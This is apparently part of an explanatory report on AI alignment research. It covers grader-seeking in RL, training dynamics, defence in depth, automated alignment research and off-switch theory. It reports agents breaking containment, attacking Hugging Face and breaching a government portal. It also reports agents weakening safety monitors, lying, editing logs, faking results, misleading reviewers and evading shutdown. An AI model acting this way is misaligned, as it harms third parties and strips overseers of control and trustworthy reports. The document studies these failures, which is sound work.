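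Another OpenAI team had rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness and accepting correction in realistic scenarios, and reported broad improvements on alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, tried to repeat this with open models and their own training data. They succeeded on GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, which also became harder to corrupt with instructions to play a bad character. The effect was much weaker on the other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect their data was not good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve.

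Some people at Anthropic are also less optimistic than Kutasov's paper might suggest. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in an update on the priorities of the company's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues chose to write about techniques that generalised unusually well, and their first attempt, which used near copies of the test, is a good example of what Lindsey describes. A company that tries many techniques and keeps the best can make progress even if most of them fail. But to tell which ones worked, it needs a test unlike any of its training data, and each test becomes less informative once developers start using it to choose their methods.

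### Models that follow the grader

In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually an automated process, scores the model's attempts. Developers hope the model will learn to do what they want, but it might instead learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which researchers call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, nobody can tell which of these the model has learned just by watching what it does.

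Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. The team, from OpenAI and the deception-testing group Apollo Research, changed what a model believed about its grader and looked at whether its behaviour changed too.

The researchers trained the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbook passages, written as if a claim about the grader were true. They didn't put the claim in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise a test. The documents described what people and graders preferred, but not how AI models behaved, so that the model could not simply imitate the behaviour it read about.

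If a model learns that graders like a certain style of code and starts using it, that doesn't show it is trying to please graders, because it may have inferred that users like the style too. This kind of inference spoiled the measurement in early trials. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. When it read that European law favored a certain style, it inferred that the leadership must support European law and adopted the style.

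The researchers therefore set the grader against somebody else. They trained two copies of the same model on opposite sets of documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred single quotation marks, for example, and users preferred double ones. In the other's, the preferences were the other way round. If G is the grader, D the other party and f the feature in question, the measure is

gap = rate of f when G wants it and D does not − rate of f when D wants it and G does not.

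A gap well above zero means that the model sides with the grader.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which was meant to improve capability and included no safety training. On 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as training went on. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set users against the leadership, or either of them against European law. So later versions were more responsive to the grader in particular.

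The researchers then ran the test with honesty instead of quotation marks. In this version, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, and then finds that it needs the tool to finish the task. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other set said the reverse. An early version of o3 broke its promise 40% of the time if it believed the grader wanted the task done, and 24% of the time if it believed the grader wanted honesty. For a late version the figures were 87% and 9%, a gap of 78 percentage points, up from 16.

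The early version was not especially honest. It broke the promise more often before reading any documents than after reading either set, perhaps because both sets kept mentioning honesty. The grader's influence is what increased during training. Højmark and colleagues' *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, adds that this also happened in a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

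The method seems to measure what it is supposed to. On a set of short programming tasks, it correctly identified which of three models the researchers had trained to please the user, which the grader and which the leadership. It also measured a gap of 86 points in a model that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the control of AI systems, had trained to reward hack, compared with 33 points in the unmodified version.

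These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the results can't show that such training fails, but they do show an obstacle it may face. If a model follows its grader, training it not to deceive people may teach it only that graders punish deception in situations like those in training. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which alignment training carried over significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. They limit their claims to the coding tasks they tested and can't rule out an unnoticed difference between the sets of documents.

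Models that Anthropic has released show signs of something similar. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic monitored activity inside Claude Opus 4.8 during reinforcement learning and found traces of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where the model never mentioned grading. Claude Fable 5 distinguished internally between environments that were easier and harder to exploit, and the distinction became stronger during training. This is weaker evidence than the o3 experiment, because a model can be aware of a grader without preferring the grader's wishes to anyone else's.

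In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The effect may appear only after far more reinforcement learning than Olmo 3 received, or it may depend on something particular to o3. Either way, the training method does not always produce it.

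### How reward-seeking can spread

Reinforcement learning increases behaviour that a model already shows at least occasionally. The model attempts a task many times, and a grader scores each attempt. Some attempts contain a given trait, such as checking the work or speculating about the grader. Training makes attempts with above-average scores more likely, along with whatever traits they contain. A trait therefore spreads if it is already reasonably common and attempts that contain it tend to score well.

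The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) expresses this as an equation, borrowing an idea from population genetics. If a behaviour appears in a fraction π of attempts, and those attempts have an average advantage Ā over the others, each round of training increases the behaviour's weight, on a logarithmic scale, by

Δθ = κη · π · Ā,

where κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. Suppose one behaviour appears in 1% of attempts with an advantage of 1, and another in 20% with an advantage of 0.2. Their gains are 0.01κη and 0.04κη. The common behaviour initially grows four times as fast, even though it is five times less useful. A rare but useful behaviour starts slowly and speeds up as it becomes more common.

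The developers of Beam estimated the constant from a single run and compared the equation's predictions with the results of 318 runs. They found that a model's behaviour before reinforcement learning was informative, but that the frequency of a behaviour could change dramatically during training. They predicted these changes more accurately when they also accounted for the advantage. They used the equation to forecast misbehaviour too, but only misbehaviour that their graders could detect.

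Reward-seeking has an advantage in this process because it helps with almost any task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training covers N equally common kinds of task. Each has its own trick, which appears in 10% of attempts at that task and helps with no other. Reward-seeking appears in only 1% of attempts, but on every task. If the tricks and reward-seeking raise scores equally, each trick's initial growth is proportional to 0.10/N and that of reward-seeking is proportional to 0.01. With five kinds of task, each trick grows twice as fast as reward-seeking. With 100 kinds, reward-seeking grows ten times as fast as any trick. They grow equally fast at 10 kinds of task, or at 100 if reward-seeking starts at 0.1% instead of 1%.

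A more detailed toy model, *Physics of RL*, leads to a similar trade-off. Enough variety in the training tasks can make reward-seeking dominate, no matter how rare it is at the start.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) turns this reasoning into a general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood checked the framework on several models and training set-ups. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking.

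This is awkward for developers, because Kutasov and colleagues found that variety in safety training makes good behaviour generalise better. Both claims can be true. Variety should help honesty generalise too, because honesty is also useful in many environments, provided that graders recognise and reward it. When the grader makes mistakes, though, a reward-seeking model scores better than an honest one, so a more accurate grader removes some of that advantage.

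The framework gives researchers a practical reason to keep working on current models. If they can predict early in a training run which traits will spread, they can change the tasks or the grader before those traits become common. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who proposed Scientist AI, thinks the problem is more fundamental and comes from training by imitation and reward.

### The Hugging Face incident

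In July 2026, a large group of agents at OpenAI got out of control during a test of their hacking ability. Redwood Research reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, running on several models. About 1,200 of them, which were supposed to work in isolation, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 took part in an attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

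A low failure rate in tests of single agents would give little reassurance about a group of this size. If each agent has an independent 2% chance of misbehaving, the chance that at least one of only 50 agents misbehaves is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If the agents can communicate, others may join in. Developers therefore need to test groups of agents as well as single ones.

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), they worked on OpenAI's premises for six days. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes a coordinated attack that lasted several days. OpenAI decided what the investigators could see. It gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and expanded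 the data after they pointed out that it was incomplete, which METR says made the report much stronger.

Axios describes the agents as trying to do well on a test, which is roughly what one would expect from reward-seeking, but also from an agent that doesn't know when to stop. We can't tell from the o3 experiments which explanation is right here. METR had separately found that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested in the same way, as Højmark and colleagues note.

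Brinsa (2026), in *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI had relaxed some of its usual restrictions for the test to see what the models were capable of. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often the same models would attack somebody in ordinary use. It is better evidence about containment, since OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated and failed. Axios reports that the investigators do not expect better security alone to prevent a repeat as agents become more capable. If they are right, companies also need to change what agents try to do, and they currently depend on training to do that.

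### Other published cases

The Hugging Face attack was the most dramatic of many incidents. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented 44 in May 2026, in an assessment of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In each, an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions. Some agents fabricated results, some gave themselves unauthorized access, and some tried to hide what they had done.

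OpenAI has also published cases. Fortune counted 19 by mid-October, most of them from May or June. In one, an agent breached an Australian government portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported that the breach happened in June and the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

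Later in October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. According to ABC News, one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested the cause could be a harmless kind of over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation. Whatever the cause, these cases are more worrying for the current approach than an ordinary mistake. Monitoring is supposed to catch failures of training, but here a failure of training led agents to weaken the monitoring, so the two protections were not independent.

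Less dramatic faults may matter more in everyday work. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes agents whose write-ups convinced AI reviewers that they had accomplished something when they had not. This occasionally happened even when the reviewer was told to look for that kind of cheating. Agents that chose their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to milder criticism. These are one researcher's observations, without a measured rate, but they point to a difficulty with using AI to supervise AI.

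The published cases do not give a failure rate, because nobody outside the companies knows how many tasks agents completed without incident or how many failures went unnoticed. Companies that look harder for failures and publish more of them will also appear less safe. So the number of cases can't show whether models are getting better or worse, though the cases do show that serious failures continued in 2026 at companies with large safety teams and access to the best available training methods.

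### When a model fails its tests

OpenAI gave up a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had done worse than its predecessor in alignment tests. This is the clearest recent case of testing that worked as intended, and it is evidence against the claim that companies never let safety results interfere with business. OpenAI has since said, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, that stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

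It also shows that alignment does not reliably improve from one model to the next. OpenAI presumably did not set out to make a more deceptive model, and by September it had a year more experience with alignment training than when it reduced o3's covert actions. The developers found out how well the training had worked only by testing the result. This is normal in most engineering, but it means that knowing whether a model is aligned depends heavily on the quality of the tests.

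Suppose a company develops 100 models, 20 of which have a serious hidden fault. If its tests catch 16 of these and reject no sound models, it releases 84 models, of which 4, or about 5%, are faulty. But if the faulty models often recognise a test and behave well during it, the tests might catch only 4. The company would then release 96 models, of which 16, or about 17%, are faulty. Because fewer models failed the tests in the second case, the company could easily conclude that its training had improved.

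It is realistic to worry that a model behaves well in tests because it recognises them. Sonnet 4.5 looked aligned until Anthropic's researchers suppressed its ability to recognise tests, and a reward-seeking model has a reason to look for signs that it is being tested. Anthropic's audit is also an example of how to respond, since the researchers found the problem and published it. Kutasov and colleagues went further and found training that improved behaviour even in situations unlike those in the training data.

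On balance, the evidence favours continuing this work over dismissing it as cosmetic, but it does not justify much confidence that the same methods will work on stronger models. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. That reason weakens as models become more capable, even if safety training stays as good as it is now.

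## Why might step-by-step safety on the current paradigm not be enough?

Developers have tested their safety methods only on models that are probably too weak to cause a catastrophe. Critics of prosaic alignment doubt that success on these models shows much about far stronger systems. They have several independent reasons.

### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, made the best-known version of the objection in his 2022 list of arguments, "AGI Ruin". He thinks developers can no longer learn from failures once an AI system is capable enough to kill everyone, because nobody would be left to fix the fault. He concludes that developers have to train and test on weaker systems, and that their methods have to work the first time anyone runs a dangerous one.

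Yudkowsky expects current safety methods to fail once systems become dangerously capable, because a stronger system has options that a weaker one lacks. A model with no chance of overpowering its developers never has to choose whether to try, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do if it could. Some faults may appear only at a dangerous level of ability, and others may return after developers have trained them away in a weaker model. If abilities grow quickly, several safety methods may fail at about the same time. Yudkowsky cites human evolution as a precedent. Natural selection favoured people who had many descendants, and for a long time human desires served that end well enough. Then, quickly by evolutionary standards, people developed advanced technology, including contraception, which let them satisfy some of those desires without having children.

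Yudkowsky thinks alignment is possible in principle, and guessed that people could do it in six months with a textbook from a hundred years in the future. But he thinks they won't get a hundred years of retries to learn what would be in that textbook. He doesn't require perfect safety, and wrote that he would accept a powerful, useful AGI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

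Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He accepts that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but thinks people can learn from failures before then. For example, researchers can build small-scale versions of alignment failures and measure how well they understand a network. He also thinks developers can keep training as capabilities gradually increase, so they don't need to make one big leap from weak systems to dangerous ones. He finds evolution a poor analogy because developers can deliberately shape training. He thinks animal breeding is a closer one, and that people carefully bred to be friendly would quite likely be friendly.

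Small steps help mainly if developers notice when something goes wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten steps separate today's models from a dangerous one, and that each step has a 5% chance of making the safety methods fail. The chance that the methods hold through all ten steps is then 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If developers find and repair four out of five failures before the next step, the risk per step falls to 1% and that chance rises to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

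Christiano is not very confident that companies will make those repairs. He expects that they can build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure won't force them to solve it. In his view, this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but affects the scientific one less. He also thinks AI could go from having a large impact to transforming the world within years, or even months, which would leave little time between steps.

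Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about deception. Yudkowsky guessed that around half of the alignment problems of superintelligence would first appear after models had begun to deceive their developers. Christiano answered that researchers could study deception in advance, and that solving it would let them study the rest. He was right about the first point, since OpenAI and others have measured and reduced deception in existing models. But they have not shown that the improvement will last in a much stronger model, which is what Yudkowsky doubts.

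Yudkowsky's argument also counts against an ideal safe design, because that design would have to work the first time too. He has said he does not expect solutions on paper to succeed either. He wants humanity to stop, find ways to make people more intelligent, and only then continue. Someone who agrees with him about current models therefore has no particular reason to prefer another design, unless its safety depends much less on trial and error.

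### Sudden changes inside a model

A narrower worry is that a deception detector that worked on earlier models may miss deception in a later model that represents it differently. Interpretability tools often look for a concept as a pattern of activity inside the network. If the later model starts keeping notes in outside files, inspecting the network may no longer reveal everything it uses. Developers could also cause the detector to fail by penalising the activity it picks up. That training may remove the deception, or it may produce deception that the detector can't see.

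Christiano agrees that some methods would break in this way, but asks why they would break just as models become dangerous. Networks constantly change how they represent things. If such changes defeat a detector, they should also defeat it in harmless models. Researchers can already train a model against a detector to see what happens. He would choose methods that have no particular reason to fail when models become dangerous.

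Step-by-step safety might not be enough if a model behaves well only because its overseers would otherwise correct it, since its behaviour may change as soon as it can disable them. Christiano takes this possibility seriously. In 2022 he was fairly confident that researchers could study reward hacking in the laboratory before it became dangerous. He was much less sure about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue other ends later. He put the chance of studying that problem properly in advance, if it arises at all, at a little over 50%.

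### Goals that come from training

Yoshua Bengio's objection does not depend on any sudden change. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a post from September 2026, he offers hypotheses about why agents misbehaved in the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The agents in that attack even tried to edit their activity logs to make it look as if they had followed the rules, according to Santos Paulo (2026), in *‘Oh my god!’: 1,206 AIs built their own secret chatroom*.

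Bengio traces such behaviour to both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Like Russell, he thinks that models pick up goals during pretraining by imitating people who have them. Reinforcement learning then adds others, such as completing tasks and pleasing human raters. The rewards stop when training ends, but the model keeps behaving as if they were still coming. Bengio calls this goal-seeking, and stresses that he is describing behaviour and not implying anything about consciousness.

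On this account, several kinds of misbehaviour have ordinary explanations. Models flatter people because raters often score flattery above an unwelcome truth. They may act to avoid replacement because staying in operation helps with almost any goal, and because self-preservation is a common theme in human writing. Agents with overlapping goals benefit from cooperating. Larger models trained for longer are better at finding ways to reach their goals, including ways their developers would have forbidden if they had thought of them. Bengio therefore expects that misbehaviour could become more severe as models become more capable, unless developers change how they train the most advanced ones.

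*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) gives some support to this. The researchers used reinforcement learning to make a model more persuasive, and several misaligned strategies became more common when they rewarded it only for how far it shifted its listener's beliefs. They then examined 42 strategies in arguments about cases from the Old Bailey, a London criminal court, with a stubborn AI model as the listener. Misrepresentation and false information were among the strategies most strongly associated with success. Several honest strategies also worked, so the model didn't have to be dishonest to earn reward, but the reward didn't penalize dishonesty either.

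The prediction about severity is less secure than the account of where goals come from. Harm depends on how often models misbehave as well as on how much damage they do each time. Suppose each generation misbehaves half as often as the last but does three times as much damage each time. Expected harm then grows by 50% per generation. If damage per failure grows by only half, expected harm falls by 25%. Bengio gives good reasons to expect damage per failure to grow, but we can't tell from them whether safety training can reduce the failure rate fast enough to offset that growth.

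Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research shares much of the pessimism about current methods but still thinks they are worth developing. He thinks no proposed technique would solve the alignment problem for superintelligent models. Even ideal interpretability tools, for example, could offer only the best explanation that a person can understand, which would not be enough if the network relied on concepts too complicated or alien for people to grasp.

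Shlegeris nevertheless thinks these limited methods might work in practice. The concepts that networks learn, or how they organise their computation, might turn out to be extremely convenient for people, even though no theory guarantees it. Anthropic's finding that a small amount of advice data improved behaviour in very different situations was one such convenient surprise. But Shlegeris warns that developers may only be able to find out whether the methods will work on a superintelligence by training one. He also complains that researchers don't clearly distinguish methods that will help from methods that work only on weak systems and have flaws the researchers can already foresee.

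### Safeguards that fail together

Companies combine several safety methods in the hope that each will catch what the others miss, an approach engineers call defence in depth. How well this works depends on whether the safeguards fail for different reasons.

Take three safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three fail together with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%. Now suppose that half of each one's failures come from a shared cause, such as a model that knows how to look harmless. The shared cause occurs 5% of the time and defeats all three. More generally, if each safeguard fails with probability p, and a share β of those failures comes from the shared cause, then

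P(all three fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)³.

With p = 0.1 and β = 0.5, this gives 0.05 + 0.000125, or about 5%, which is 50 times the figure for independent failures. Even if only a tenth of the failures come from the shared cause, the result is about 1.1%.

Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness leaves the risk at about 5%. A safeguard that fails 30% of the time, but for unrelated reasons, would cut it to about 1.5%. A mediocre safeguard can therefore reduce risk more than a good one if it fails in different circumstances from the existing ones.

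*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, by Leonard Dung and Florian Mai, examines how far seven alignment techniques share the same weaknesses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's ratings, while reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses ratings from an AI system that applies written principles. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model in the hope that the model will outperform the supervisor. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and alters the activity inside a network that corresponds to a concept such as honesty. In iterated amplification, a person divides a hard task among weaker AI systems and trains a stronger system on the combined result. The seventh technique is Scientist AI.

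Dung and Mai check each technique against seven conditions that might defeat it:

- Developers are unwilling or unable to pay the alignment tax.
- Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Models start pretending to be aligned early in training.
- AI systems collude.
- Training on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general (emergent misalignment).
- Judging a piece of work is not much easier than producing it.
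- A model generalises from its alignment training in a dangerous way.

In the table, "yes" means the condition might make the technique fail. A question mark means that the answer is unclear or that the paper's own table contradicts its discussion.

| Technique | Tax | Capability | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Judging | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
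| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | ? | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | ? | ? | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | ? | no | ? | no | no | no |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation are cheap and fit easily into current training, but they are vulnerable to the same five of the seven failure conditions, so a company that used all three would still have little protection if one of those five arose. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, since only bad generalisation might make both fail. Bad generalisation threatens every technique except Scientist AI, which has few clear weaknesses but would probably be expensive. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded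 projects might be better placed to pay for it than companies that fear falling behind.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and readers can't get a value for β from the table. A "yes" means only that the chance of failure is not negligible, so the chance could be 2% or 60%. Dung and Mai also leave out monitoring and safety evaluations, which might fail for different reasons. These would not necessarily be independent, though, as OpenAI found when its agents weakened the company's safety monitoring.

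Safeguards that share weaknesses also succeed together. If models do not start deceiving people early in training, none of the techniques will fail for that reason. A company that relies on similar methods is betting on a few facts about how trained networks behave, and Shlegeris hopes those facts will be favourable.

### Using AI to finish the research

Some researchers think that current methods only have to work on AI systems that can do alignment research, not on a superintelligence, because those systems can then find better methods for their successors. Christiano expects that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it will also greatly speed up alignment research. He adds that in almost every field, checking a solution is much easier than producing one.

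*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* provides the best evidence so far that AI can do some of this work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran the experiment in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents up to 48 hours to reduce one of ten faults, such as deception or flattery, in a small open model. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved results on a test that the agents had never seen.

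The researchers also collected ideas for seven of the faults from 28 people with experience in AI safety. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents because they could revise their methods, while the people could not, and because their best result came from roughly 150 attempts. But the agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

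In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 improved an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% in an automated alignment audit, close to the 72% of the released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. This experiment is much closer to what the plan requires, because a weaker system helped align a stronger one.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only faults that existing tests can measure, and that they did not check whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. They also found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Mostly the agents retested the same method to get a lucky score, but a few tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the AI system that reviewed their proposals. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating,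 but a system that tried harder to avoid detection might cheat more successfully.

The main objection concerns research that no test can score. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that the plan could fail even if no AI system tries to sabotage it. At each stage, people and AI agents would have to estimate the probability that the next model is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden objective. They can't test this by giving the model a chance to do serious harm, so they have to weigh indirect evidence. People are bad at such judgements, and agents that learn from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that people miss. If the estimate is too optimistic, developers may deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

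The evidence is also vulnerable to common-cause failure. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all provide evidence that a model is not scheming, but rely on the same theory of how models behave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of scheming is 50% before anyone reads the papers. A safe model always produces a reassuring paper, and a scheming one does so half the time. If the papers are independent, ten reassuring results reduce the chance of scheming to about 0.1%. But if there is a 20% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and all ten papers would then be reassuring even if the model were scheming, the chance of scheming is still about 17%. More papers based on the same theory would hardly reduce it.

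Joe Carlsmith is more optimistic about part of the work. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, he argues that much alignment research consists of experiments that look like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating, although he thinks other kinds of alignment research are harder to judge. That fits the evidence from Chen and colleagues, whose agents did well where they could test whether they had succeeded.

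Even so, AI might speed up capability research more than safety research. A reader commenting on *Can we safely automate alignment research* points out that developers can measure capability by a concrete result such as revenue, while assessing alignment depends on fallible human judgement. Developers can also recover from a failed attempt to make a model more capable. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Carlsmith says that safety work has to outpace capability growth or restrain it at every stage. Governments and companies could therefore help the plan succeed by slowing capability research, even if safety research went no faster.

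Estimates of how much all this might achieve are little more than guesses. One supporter thinks that a huge amount of ordinary machine learning research, done very well with the help of powerful AI, could reduce the risk of an AI takeover from 50% to 5%. A critic replied that this 90% reduction can't be right, because the methods would tend to succeed or fail together. The critic is right that the methods' chances of success aren't independent, but the methods could still remove most of the risk if whatever would make them all fail is unlikely.

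### What would tell the sides apart?

Researchers can test some of these disagreements on models that are not yet dangerous. They could predict how well a safety method will work on the next, more capable generation, then apply it unchanged. If such predictions held for several generations, Christiano's view of gradual change would become more plausible. Repeated surprises would favour Yudkowsky's view, especially if serious faults appeared with no milder version in earlier models.

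Developers could test for common-cause failure by making 10,000 attempts to get past three safeguards that each miss 10% of attempts. If the safeguards fail independently, about ten attempts should get past all three. If half of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause, about 500 should. The attempts would have to include attacks by capable models, since attacks by simpler models may not reveal a shared weakness.

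Researchers could test Bengio's account by comparing versions of one model that have had different amounts of reinforcement learning, under the same restrictions. His account predicts that the versions with more training would find more harmful ways to complete their tasks, unless the reward penalised them for it. If better alignment training kept both the frequency and the severity of misbehaviour down as capabilities grew, that would count against his prediction.

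For automated research, Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an AI agent hide errors in a collection of papers while reviewers, with AI help, try to find them. Researchers could also give agents problems that people solved after the agents' training data ends, then check the agents' answers against the known solutions. The plan would look much safer if reviewers kept finding most of the errors as the agents became more capable.

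Failures in these tests would be more informative than successes, because one failure shows that a method doesn't carry over to the next model, while a method that works on ten successive models could still fail on the eleventh. Critics could make the successes more informative by stating in advance the capability level at which they expect current methods to fail and what the failure would look like.

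## Can an AI system be designed so that its safety can be proved?

Unlike a test, a mathematical proof covers every case that fits its assumptions, so it could reassure developers about a system much stronger than any they had tested. Stuart Russell and his colleagues have tried to prove safety for machines that are uncertain about what people want. MIRI looked for a theory of how a trustworthy agent would reason. A newer programme, guaranteed safe AI, would let an AI system act only if a separate checker can prove that the action is acceptable.

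### Machines that are unsure what people want

Russell (2022) argues in *If We Succeed* that building machines that pursue fixed objectives is a mistake, because people can rarely state their objectives completely and correctly. Such a machine also has a reason to resist being switched off.

In Russell's alternative, the machine's task is to satisfy a person's preferences without being told what they are. It starts with a probability for each possible set of preferences and updates these probabilities as the person acts, gives orders or makes requests. Researchers call this an assistance game.

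*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) used this idea to work out when a robot would leave its off switch alone. The robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human decide. Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to the action being worth +10 to the human and 0.4 to it being worth −10, and the human knows which value is correct.

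| The robot's choice | If the action is good (60%) | If the action is bad (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the human decide | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Letting the human decide is best because she stops the action only when it is bad. It gains 4 over acting at once, which is the expected loss she prevents (0.4 × 10). If U is the action's value to a human who always chooses correctly, the gain over the robot's next best option is

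Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) }.

Here the gain is 4, the smaller of 6 and 4. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot is unsure whether the action would be good or bad. Nobody has to program the robot to obey, because the human's decision gives it useful information about the action.

The benefit of deferring disappears when the robot is certain. If it is sure the action is worth +10, acting and deferring both yield 10. If it also thinks the human sometimes makes mistakes, it does better by disabling the switch. Let p be the robot's probability that the action is good and e the chance that the human chooses wrongly. Acting is worth 10(2p − 1) and deferring is worth 10(p − e), so deferring is better only if p < 1 − e, meaning that the robot's confidence in the action is lower than the human's chance of choosing correctly. A robot that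 is 60% sure should defer to anyone who is right more than 60% of the time, but one that is 99% sure would overrule a person who is right 95% of the time.

People sometimes want a machine to overrule a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. A very capable machine might have equally good reasons to overrule adults, but if it were overconfident, it would overrule them when it shouldn't. In their model, the human's decision is also the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself.

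*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any pattern of beliefs and human error, because the original paper's assumptions about both were typically unrealistic. But the robot's beliefs may contain a programming mistake.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how much damage this can do. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the older name for assistance games.) A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The human knows which it is and gives the robot instructions. There is a 10% chance that the programmers have made a sign error, so that the robot counts the loss of 50 as a gain of 54. A robot with this error takes the risky action whatever the human tells it. Even with perfect instructions, the human can then expect at most

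0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05,

so she would be better off without the robot. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot sees no reason to obey it.

If the programmers force the robot to obey the shutdown command, the human can expect 0.9. But the loss returns if the robot can avoid the situation in which the button works. Rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't solve this either. A large reward makes even a sound robot shut down when it has no need to. A reward equal to what the robot would otherwise expect fails if the robot can gain even slightly by avoiding the button.

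Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on weaker assumptions, such as one small, verified module working correctly. The objection is strong because people most need an off switch when the designers have made a mistake elsewhere.

Learning preferences from behaviour is also hard. Russell points out that a machine watching someone lose at chess might conclude that the player wanted to lose. Preferences change too, and a machine might nudge people towards ones that are easier to satisfy.

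Some ambiguity about the human's goal remains even if the human makes no mistakes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) analyses a machine that assumes people take the best action for their goal. Suppose one action is best under the true goal, while under a rival goal that action and one other are equally good. If the machine initially assigns the two goals equal probability, seeing the action raises the probability of the true goal only to two thirds. The paper also studies people who choose actions to teach the machine their goal, and a machine that interprets those actions accordingly.

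The off-switch theorem is sound, but it applies to a machine with explicit probabilities over human preferences, and today's leading language models don't work that way. In 2022 Russell thought it likely that the field would return within a decade to modular systems built on logic and probability. So far it has moved further towards large trained networks, and engineers therefore still have no direct way to apply the theorem to the most capable systems.

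### A theory before a machine

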